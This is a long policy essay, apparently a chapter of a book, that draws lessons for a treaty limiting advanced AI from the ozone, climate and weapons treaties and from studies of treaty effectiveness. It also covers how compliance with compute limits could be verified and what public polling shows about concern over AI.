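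Air measurements in East Asia traced much of the increase to eastern China. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts the region's share at around 60 per cent, while Science News gives about half. Monitoring stations elsewhere were too few to locate the rest. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese factories using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

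China responded quickly. According to the German science news service idw, it told other members that its inspectors had found some banned substances, though far less than the air measurements implied, and reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2021) reported that China also announced six new testing laboratories and proposed heavier fines. From 2018 to 2019 global emissions fell by about as much as they had risen.

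Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) estimate in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in foam and other products than it did before 2013. Some of that will leak, but they think the world has probably avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

Air samples reported in *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* show that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical, in 2021 and 2022. The treaty lets companies make some ozone-destroying substances as ingredients for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* suggests that unreported production of this kind has grown.

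Five years of cheating did little harm to the ozone layer because the illicit gas added only a small amount to what was already in the air. A limit on AI might fail after a breach that long. It also helped that outsiders could detect the gas by sampling the air, without entering a Chinese factory.

### Why the climate treaties did less

Ten years after Montreal, governments tried a similar treaty on greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average, measured over 2008 to 2012. Barrett (1998) warned in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that the protocol might not achieve even those reductions.

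Ten years later, Barrett argued that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts, all at once. In his view, Kyoto did none of these. The United States never ratified it. China and India joined because it did not require them to cut emissions. Russia's industry had shrunk so much since 1990 that its limit was well above its emissions, and it could sell the difference to other countries. Canada accepted a real cut, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent over its target.

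The Kyoto Protocol had a penalty for exceeding its emissions limits. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the penalty depended on that country's cooperation, since it could refuse to accept the next period's limit unless the limit was high enough to cancel the penalty, or it could break that limit as well.

Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organisation (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled that they broke its rules. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President Bush needed to win in 2004. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The European Union could punish the United States directly, and had a reason to. When a country emits too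 much carbon dioxide, by contrast, the damage is spread over everyone, so no single country has much reason to pay for punishing it.

Events after 2008 partly confirmed Barrett's expectations. Canada withdrew from Kyoto in 2011. All the countries that stayed in for the first period met their targets, though several bought credits to do so, and the recession that began in 2008 helped. Global emissions still rose, because most of the growth was in countries without limits. Members complied better than Barrett had expected, but their compliance did little for the climate.

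Montreal's trade ban would be hard to copy for greenhouse gases because CFCs were in a short list of products, while nearly everything takes energy to make. Two identical steel bars from the same country can have different carbon footprints if their factories used different sources of electricity. A broad ban on trade with countries outside the treaty would avoid the need to calculate each product's footprint, but it would hurt the countries imposing it and might start a trade war. Barrett therefore recommends separate agreements for particular gases and industries, so that the hardest part to enforce does not weaken the rest. In 2026 the European Union began applying a related idea, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and some other goods.

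The ozone and climate treaties also differed in their costs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), Cass Sunstein concludes that the United States will not adopt a climate treaty until its perceived costs and benefits are much more favorable. Daniel Magraw replied that Sunstein played down important differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide. Both may be right, since a government can act on an unreliable estimate of costs and benefits.

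Governments abandoned imposed limits in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each country sets its own target, reports on its progress and is supposed to set a tougher target every five years, but there is no penalty for missing it. This solved the participation problem, at least for a while. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming of about 2.8°C this century under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. That is real progress, but part of it comes from cheaper solar panels and batteries, and it is hard to say how much the agreement helped lower their prices.

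Better substitutes again made restraint easier. DuPont and other CFC makers were well placed to develop replacements and sell them as the treaty phased out CFCs. Oil companies and coal miners had no comparable prospect of earning more from a climate treaty. AI companies might profit from a rule favouring safer systems, since they would build them, but a complete ban on superintelligence would leave them with nothing comparable to sell.

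### Germs and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969. American officials thought them unreliable, had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and did not want to advertise a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. They therefore lost little by giving up the weapons. The Soviet government greatly expanded its programme after signing the convention and becoming one of its three official keepers. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many in an organisation called Biopreparat that appeared to make civilian medicines and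 vaccines.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed an appeal to the Security Council. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

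Soviet scientists who later described the programme said many of them had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, or they might have missed the programme, since equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but accepts that governments would struggle to agree on new duties today.

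The Biological Weapons Convention did not fail entirely. Hardly any government has openly claimed a right to biological weapons since it took effect, and most countries probably never wanted them. But the Soviet case shows that a ban may achieve little when a government wants the weapon, other countries cannot inspect its laboratories, and breaking the rule brings no definite punishment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Members may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside the treaty, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their own countries to join. American manufacturers warned before the Senate vote in 1997 that staying out could cost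 them as much as $600 million a year in exports.

Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in Kentucky in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. This qualifies Anders Sandberg's view, mentioned earlier, that chemical weapons were easy to ban because nobody really wanted them. Countries had wanted them enough to build these stockpiles, but modern armies can protect themselves against gas, and other weapons usually work better.

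Violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention have involved governments that did find chemical weapons useful. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb it. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine on several occasions. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN investigation, and members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021. In 2018 someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

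A member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. A government may be reluctant to accuse another without being sure what the inspectors will find. The regime has been good at destroying large stocks that governments had decided to give up, but much worse at finding a few kilograms that a government wants to hide.

### A taboo without a treaty

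Scientists have mostly avoided creating children from gene-edited embryos, though no binding global treaty forbids it. Changes made at that stage can pass to all of a person's descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

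Many countries ban heritable gene editing in their own laws, and a 1997 European convention bans it for its members. The temptation has also been small, because parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually test several embryos and choose a healthy one, without risking accidental changes elsewhere in the child's genes. The taboo may weaken as editing improves. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced nearly $30 million in funding for research on whether heritable editing could be done safely. He Jiankui's case is also weak evidence of how well outsiders can detect a violation, because he announced it himself.

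### Do treaties usually work?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2022) examines how treaties perform on average, which is useful to know when individual cases differ so much. The researchers searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

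Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the combined results showed no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

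Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help treaties was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by small groups of governments appeared to do better than those with many parties. The effects looked largest around the time of signing. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports much smaller effects after ratification and none after a treaty came into force. This may mean that the attention and the contact between officials matter more than the law.

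On this evidence, an AI treaty that only required companies and governments to report what they were doing would probably achieve little. The importance of enforcement is also consistent with Barrett's analysis. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, and Barrett's steel example suggests this is because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so each can withdraw benefits from the other.

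But statistics of this kind have a serious problem, which economists call *selection on unobservables*. Countries choose whether to join a treaty, and those that join may differ from the rest in ways that nobody has measured. If the countries that join a treaty against torture were already planning to stop torturing people, they will torture less than non-members even if the treaty changes nothing.

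Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, used placebo tests to measure how much this matters. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of subjects that have little to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature, and added WTO membership to each, leaving the analyses otherwise unchanged. Membership appeared to have a significant effect 34 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 10 per cent expected by chance. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly absurd results, including an apparent 8 per cent fall in infant mortality. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

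Chaudoin and colleagues published their work six years before Hoffman's synthesis, but it casts doubt on one of the synthesis's more surprising results. Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, had two of the largest beneficial effects among studies of social and civil liberties, one of them a fall in child labour. Chaudoin and colleagues would expect studies to find this sort of effect even if it were not real.

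Selection usually makes treaties look better than they are, but it can also make them look worse, so it doesn't necessarily strengthen the finding that most of them fail. A government may join a treaty because it already has a bad problem or a bad reputation, much as people go to hospital because they are already sick. Selection also doesn't prove that a treaty had no effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract governments that already intend to comply and also hold them to it later, when they might otherwise have changed their minds.

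Comparing members with non-members also works badly for the most successful treaties. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no non-members to compare, and a thicker ozone layer would protect them anyway. A treaty that prevents a war likewise protects countries that never joined it. Analysts also disagree about what counts as success. As *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes, some ask whether a treaty solved the problem and others whether it changed what governments did, and Kyoto would look quite different on the two tests.

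The 53 treaties are also a tiny share of the more than 250,000 that exist, and researchers studied the ones with good data rather than a random sample. The apparent benefit of enforcement may also be partly due to selection, because governments are more willing to accept penalties when they already expect to obey the rule. The China episode is a counterexample, since exposing the CFC-11 emissions led to action before anyone imposed a sanction. The synthesis is good evidence that signing a treaty guarantees very little, but weaker evidence about the effects of any particular treaty design.

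### Technologies that people left alone

Societies also restrain technology without treaties. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied.

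- Geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
- Nuclear power would have saved money and lives in many countries that restricted it. Safety rules raised the cost of building plants in the United States about tenfold, and Italy banned them.
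- Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by other methods.

Social norms accounted for much of the restraint in all three cases. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would have lost its standing among doctors, regardless of any fine. Regulators also had more reason to block than to approve, because people blame them when they approve something that goes wrong but seldom when they block something useful. Restraint could also reinforce itself. Companies that built fewer reactors learned less about building them cheaply, and opponents of geoengineering could cite a lack of evidence that it was safe, though only research could have supplied that evidence.

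These cases show that people do not always use a technology, even when its total benefit is large. But AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason for doubt is that it is unclear who was tempted to use these technologies. Releasing a vaccine a month earlier would have been worth a great deal to the public, but it might not have earned Pfizer much more. The health benefits of nuclear power are similarly spread over millions of people who breathe cleaner air. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. The taboo on geoengineering was also fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

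AI Impacts considers public support for the present system of nuclear safety "gravely mistaken", and many people would say the same about support for restricting challenge trials. If so, societies can strongly restrain technologies without being good at choosing which ones to restrain. Partial restraint can work for nuclear power, where half as many plants produce about half as much waste. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, norms that stopped nine projects out of ten might not be enough.

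If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?* cites American controls on nuclear fission, drugs, television and even hairdressing as evidence that people are good at slowing technology down. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026) takes the opposite view, claiming that no regulatory regime has ever completely contained a powerful technology. Both can be right, because regulation can work without containing a technology completely. The CFC-11 breach shows that the Montreal Protocol's control was incomplete, yet the ozone layer is recovering.

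Neither list shows how often restraint works. Suppose societies have faced 100 profitable but dangerous technologies and held back from 20 of them. A chapter about those 20 could lead readers to conclude that restraint is normal, while a longer chapter about 30 of the other 80 could lead them to conclude that it is impossible. Every example in both chapters would be accurate, but the true rate would be one in five. AI Impacts' collection cannot show the rate either, because it includes only successes.

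The cases are missing for systematic reasons. A technology that nobody developed leaves few traces, so failures are easier to list than successes. Lists of successes tend to include things that few people wanted, since those are the easiest to give up. Studies of treaties leave out agreements that governments tried and failed to reach, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. Once a treaty solves a problem, the problem soon drops out of the news, so people who judge by the conflicts they hear about are judging mostly by unsolved ones.

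### The same questions for AI

It would be better to choose cases by what people knew at the start, but nobody has done this for dangerous technologies in general. Asking the same questions of every case at least prevents a writer from making a separate excuse for each exception. In the table below, 2 means that the answer favoured restraint, 1 that it was mixed and 0 that it worked against restraint. The scores are rough judgements based on the history above and in the previous section, and a question mark shows a score that a reasonable person could easily change.

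| Regime | Was the danger clear? | Was restraint cheap? | Could others see cheating? | Did outsiders lose much? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Held, despite a large breach |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1? | 0 | 2 | 0 | Members complied, but global emissions rose |
| Paris Agreement | 2 | 1? | 2? | 0 | Nearly all joined, but targets are too weak |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 2 | 1? | 0 | 0 | Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |
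| Chemical Weapons Convention | 2 | 1? | 1 | 1 | Declared stocks gone, some use since |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2 | 1? | 1 | 1? | Mostly held |
| INF Treaty | 2 | 1? | 1 | 0 | Held for three decades, then collapsed |
| Heritable genome editing (no global treaty) | 1? | 2? | 1? | 1? | Mostly held so far |
| A limit on training the most capable AI | 1? | 0 | 1? | 1? | Not yet tried |

The scores in each row should not be added up, because a high score on one question may not make up for a zero on another. Everyone understood that germ weapons were dangerous, but that did not stop the Soviet programme. In this small group, the regimes without a zero have mostly held, while those with one broke, collapsed or achieved less than the problem required. The pattern is suggestive, but it is easy to give a treaty a low score when you already know that it failed, and Barrett remarks that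 protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

AI's clearest weakness as a candidate for a ban is the cost of restraint, since companies and governments expect enormous gains from more capable systems. AI's score on this would rise if a limit still allowed most profitable uses, or if their leaders came to believe that the next systems would be too dangerous to profit from.

The last column of scores depends most on what negotiators do. Members of a treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside it, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol threatened to stop trading in CFCs. But American export controls already limit what China can buy, so China would have less to lose by staying out. The treaty would have to offer access to chips as a reward for joining.

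## Whether limits on AI could be checked

The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed secret for so long partly because no foreign inspector could enter its laboratories. Checking compliance with a limit on AI therefore seems to require inspectors. But governments often refuse inspection even when they would prefer an agreement to an arms race, and even when they are not cheating.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing not to build weapons they would only match. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), argues that they seldom agree because inspections thorough enough to expose cheating can also endanger an honest country. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it, and sometimes no level of inspection is both revealing enough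 and safe enough. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a country can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival look anywhere.

Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could track, but not armies or air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspectors.

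### How much inspection is too much

A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows how a deal can fail although both sides want it. Suppose a country would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if inspectors caught it. If they catch cheats with probability *d*, cheating brings an average of

30(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 30 − 40*d*,

which is positive unless *d* is at least 75 per cent.

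The deal is worth 12 to the inspecting country. But its inspectors also learn about the other side's defences, and the inspecting country could gain 20*d* by breaking the deal and exploiting that knowledge. If *d* is 75 per cent, it would gain 15, so breaking the deal would be the better choice. The inspected country is safe only if *d* is no more than 60 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating.

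Negotiators could make this deal work in two ways. They could halve what inspectors learn about other matters, so that even perfect inspection would be worth only 10 to a country that broke the deal, and the inspected side would be safe. Or they could reduce the gain from cheating from 30 to 15, so that a 60 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a complete ban, because a secret extra weapon changes less when a country already has 100.

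Data centres make the problem worse when they serve both commerce and defence. A bank, a drug company and an air force might all rent computing power in the same building. Inspectors who examined everything would see the air force's work, but if they skipped that part, a forbidden training run could be hidden there. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspection is less risky in a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, where foreigners already know a good deal, than in one where the state conceals more. This fits Chatham House's judgement that China could not accept outside inspectors with access to its models. Inspection would be riskier in the United States than this reasoning suggests, though, because American AI companies also work for the armed forces.

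Inspecting AI also risks exposing its owner's secrets. The American inspectors at Votkinsk could check missiles at the factory gate without learning much about how the factory made them. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector who examined the weights directly would be handling what the owner most wants to protect.

### What an outsider could observe

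Two long studies published in July 2025 consider how governments could check compliance with rules on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), is a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The studies share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is not fully independent. Both concentrate on chips, which are harder to hide or copy than data and algorithms.

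According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm that what a company reports is true and within the rules, that its known data centres are doing no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden ones. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a false report, an 80 per cent chance of detecting unreported work at a known data centre, and a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A government that wants to cheat will build a hidden data centre, so the chance of catching it is only 30 per cent. Adding two independent and equally effective methods of finding hidden sites would raise this to about 66 per cent.

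**Chips.** Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the scrapyard by checking a random sample against a register. If a country had registered a million chips and diverted 10,000 of them, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling cannot detect chips that were never registered, and millions were sold before any register existed. It can confirm where a chip is, but not how it is being used. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, but no international register tracks them.

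Satellites can photograph large data centres and detect their heat, and governments can monitor electricity supplies. These methods exist today and need no permission from the country concerned. They would miss a well-hidden site, and might miss training spread over many small ones. They also reveal little about what a data centre is computing. Power meters inside the building could show whether the chips were working harder than the company claimed, but only roughly. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 5 per cent amounts to 5,000 chips, enough for what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale AI if they run for several months.

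A company could keep records of its training, including the data, the code and snapshots of the model taken at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from one snapshot to the next, and check whether they got roughly the same result. Faked records might still pass, and researchers have not finished developing tests that would catch them.

The records contain the company's most valuable secrets, so Harack and colleagues propose a way to check them without handing them over:

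1. While a model trains, hardware in the data centre produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that identifies the data without revealing them.
2. The company later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the string, run the inspectors' tests and release only the result.

Inspectors can also keep their tests secret. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) explains that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass.

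Some of the technology exists. Recent Nvidia chips support *confidential computing*, which lets several parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the answer. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this. Harack thinks it is probably good enough to start checking commercial models, but would not trust it with state secrets, because it was not built to withstand attacks by a great power. Baker and colleagues are more worried about the hardware, and report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's confidential computing technologies.

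A company that breaks the rules needs employees to help it, and any of them might report it. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If each of OpenAI's 287 had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A government that wanted to break the rules could choose a small, loyal group and watch them closely, and AI that writes code and runs experiments will reduce the number of people needed.

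Governments could set up a whistleblower programme quickly, because it needs no new technology. But they could not be sure when anyone would come forward. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Harack and colleagues would use staff mainly to support other methods. Baker and colleagues think staff could provide a separate assurance of compliance, but they call its reliability unclear.

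**National intelligence.** Spies and intercepted messages might reveal any kind of violation, and governments already use both. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). International inspectors have often relied on tips from national agencies. But intelligence is unlikely to let a government continuously track every computation in a rival's data centres, and a smaller country may have to trust what a larger one tells it.

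Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are human (staff reports, interviews and intelligence) and three are hardware (security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power). The layers may fail together more often than this suggests, because a government with very good counterintelligence could frustrate whistleblowers, interviewers and foreign spies at the same time. But tampering with the hardware requires people, so the human layers also protect the hardware ones.

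### Time, money and inspectors

The two studies differ on how soon the hardware could be ready. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install separate monitoring devices after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, or millions in total, and they list several unsolved design problems. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate. A few months therefore looks optimistic for a system that the United States and China would both trust, though it may be realistic for a trial.

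Adding new security features to the chips themselves would take longer. Harack and colleagues expect it would be several years before redesigned chips made up a meaningful share of the total. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Manufacturers have sold many more chips since that estimate, so replacing all of them would cost much more. Still, $120 billion is less than 5 per cent of world military spending in 2016, and a government that believed AI could threaten its survival could afford its share.

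Hiring inspectors might be harder. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn at leading AI companies. In the records it uses from 33 arms control treaties, the parties to two-country treaties nearly always inspected each other, while treaties with many members used international inspectors about ten times as often. A limit that began with the United States and China might therefore have to switch to international inspectors once other countries joined. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would avoid the reluctance that has kept members of the chemical weapons treaty from ever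 demanding a short-notice inspection.

### A limit that wears away

In late 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Scher, who worked on the draft, had earlier surveyed possible ways to check such agreements in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The draft bases its limits on training on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

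*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), takes most of its methods from earlier research at the same institute. One of its authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. The proposed regime would register chips, check who buys them and limit how many chips factories make. Chips might also be designed to stop working unless a licence is regularly renewed, or to connect only to a small, fixed group of other chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that much of this hardware is not ready. They prefer a limit on compute to a test for dangerous abilities because a test can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

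A limit of 16 chips makes sense today. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. After three years, the same capability would need 1/27 of the compute if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 1/216 if it improves sixfold.

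| Yearly improvement in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years for what first took 10²⁴ | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |

In the sixfold case, the training run would fall below even the level at which monitoring starts. Faster chips would shorten the times further.

A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which both verification studies and the compute proposal cite, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 2.8-fold a year (range 1.8 to 5.3), and after three years it would be about 1/23 of what it was (range 1/6 to 1/147). In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. Sixfold a year is a little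 faster than these estimates, but even the slowest of them would weaken a fixed limit considerably.

The simplest remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts with the power to revise it quickly, much as the European Commission can update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a new law. If tests of general ability showed that a new model trained with a tenth of the compute matched an old one, the panel could cut the limit to a tenth of its level, with a margin for error. But each cut would bring smaller companies and universities under inspection, and governments would have to agree to it.

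Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed amount of compute or any particular capability can be kept out of reach indefinitely. They would use the limit to gain time for governments to study the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also slow chip manufacturing or restrict expensive experiments on better algorithms.

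The draft treaty goes further and would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban would address the cause of the problem, but compliance would be very difficult to check, because a few people with modest equipment may be able to develop a new algorithm, and the result may fit in a short document. A cap on large training runs might slow this research without a separate ban, if companies need large experiments to find out which ideas work.

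### Which agreements could be checked

Harack and colleagues judged several kinds of agreement by whether governments could check them now or after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that algorithms will improve rapidly and that developers can easily spread training across many sites.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
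|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate some misuse | The same |
| Detect AI emergencies by monitoring computing, and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Governments could begin with steps that need little checking, such as joint research and sharing information about risks. An incident hotline would also need little checking, since each side would at least know whether the other answered. Willing companies could already let outsiders test their commercial models without sharing the weights.

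The methods for checking a cap on training still need development. The "yes" in the table is a forecast by researchers who work on verification, and it depends on governments paying for the equipment and allowing it into their data centres. A halt to all large training runs might be easier to check than a cap that allowed some of them, because inspectors would not need to know much about each run. Patterns in power use can help show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one, but they are too crude to show what kind of model it is. Checking a halt would still require a way to find hidden data centres.

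Some promises may never be checkable with much confidence. Small-scale uses of AI leave little physical trace, and military software runs on the equipment that armies least want foreigners to examine. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutrons. Nobody yet has a comparable instrument that shows in advance whether an AI system will behave dangerously, though research into the inner workings of models may eventually provide one.

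Probably nobody can check whether the United States and China are following the 2024 accord that keeps AI out of nuclear command. To confirm that an American or Chinese launch system contains no AI, foreign inspectors would have to study it so closely that they might learn how to disable it. Neither country is likely to allow that, so each has to rely on the other's fear that AI might start a war by mistake.

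## Whether AI is being treated as a shared danger

A promise that nobody can check will last only while each side fears the consequences of breaking it. Governments could learn to fear AI from voters, experts or an accident. Accidents happened in 2026, but much of the public was already uneasy about AI.

### What people tell pollsters

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Across the countries, a median of 34 per cent felt more concerned than excited, 16 per cent felt more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. The survey did not include China.

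Polls about AI in daily life are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because respondents may be thinking of lost jobs or faked videos. Some American polls are more relevant. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that policy, but a think tank that wants America to lead in AI also found support for caution. Its poll with Gallup the same year found that about four in five Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

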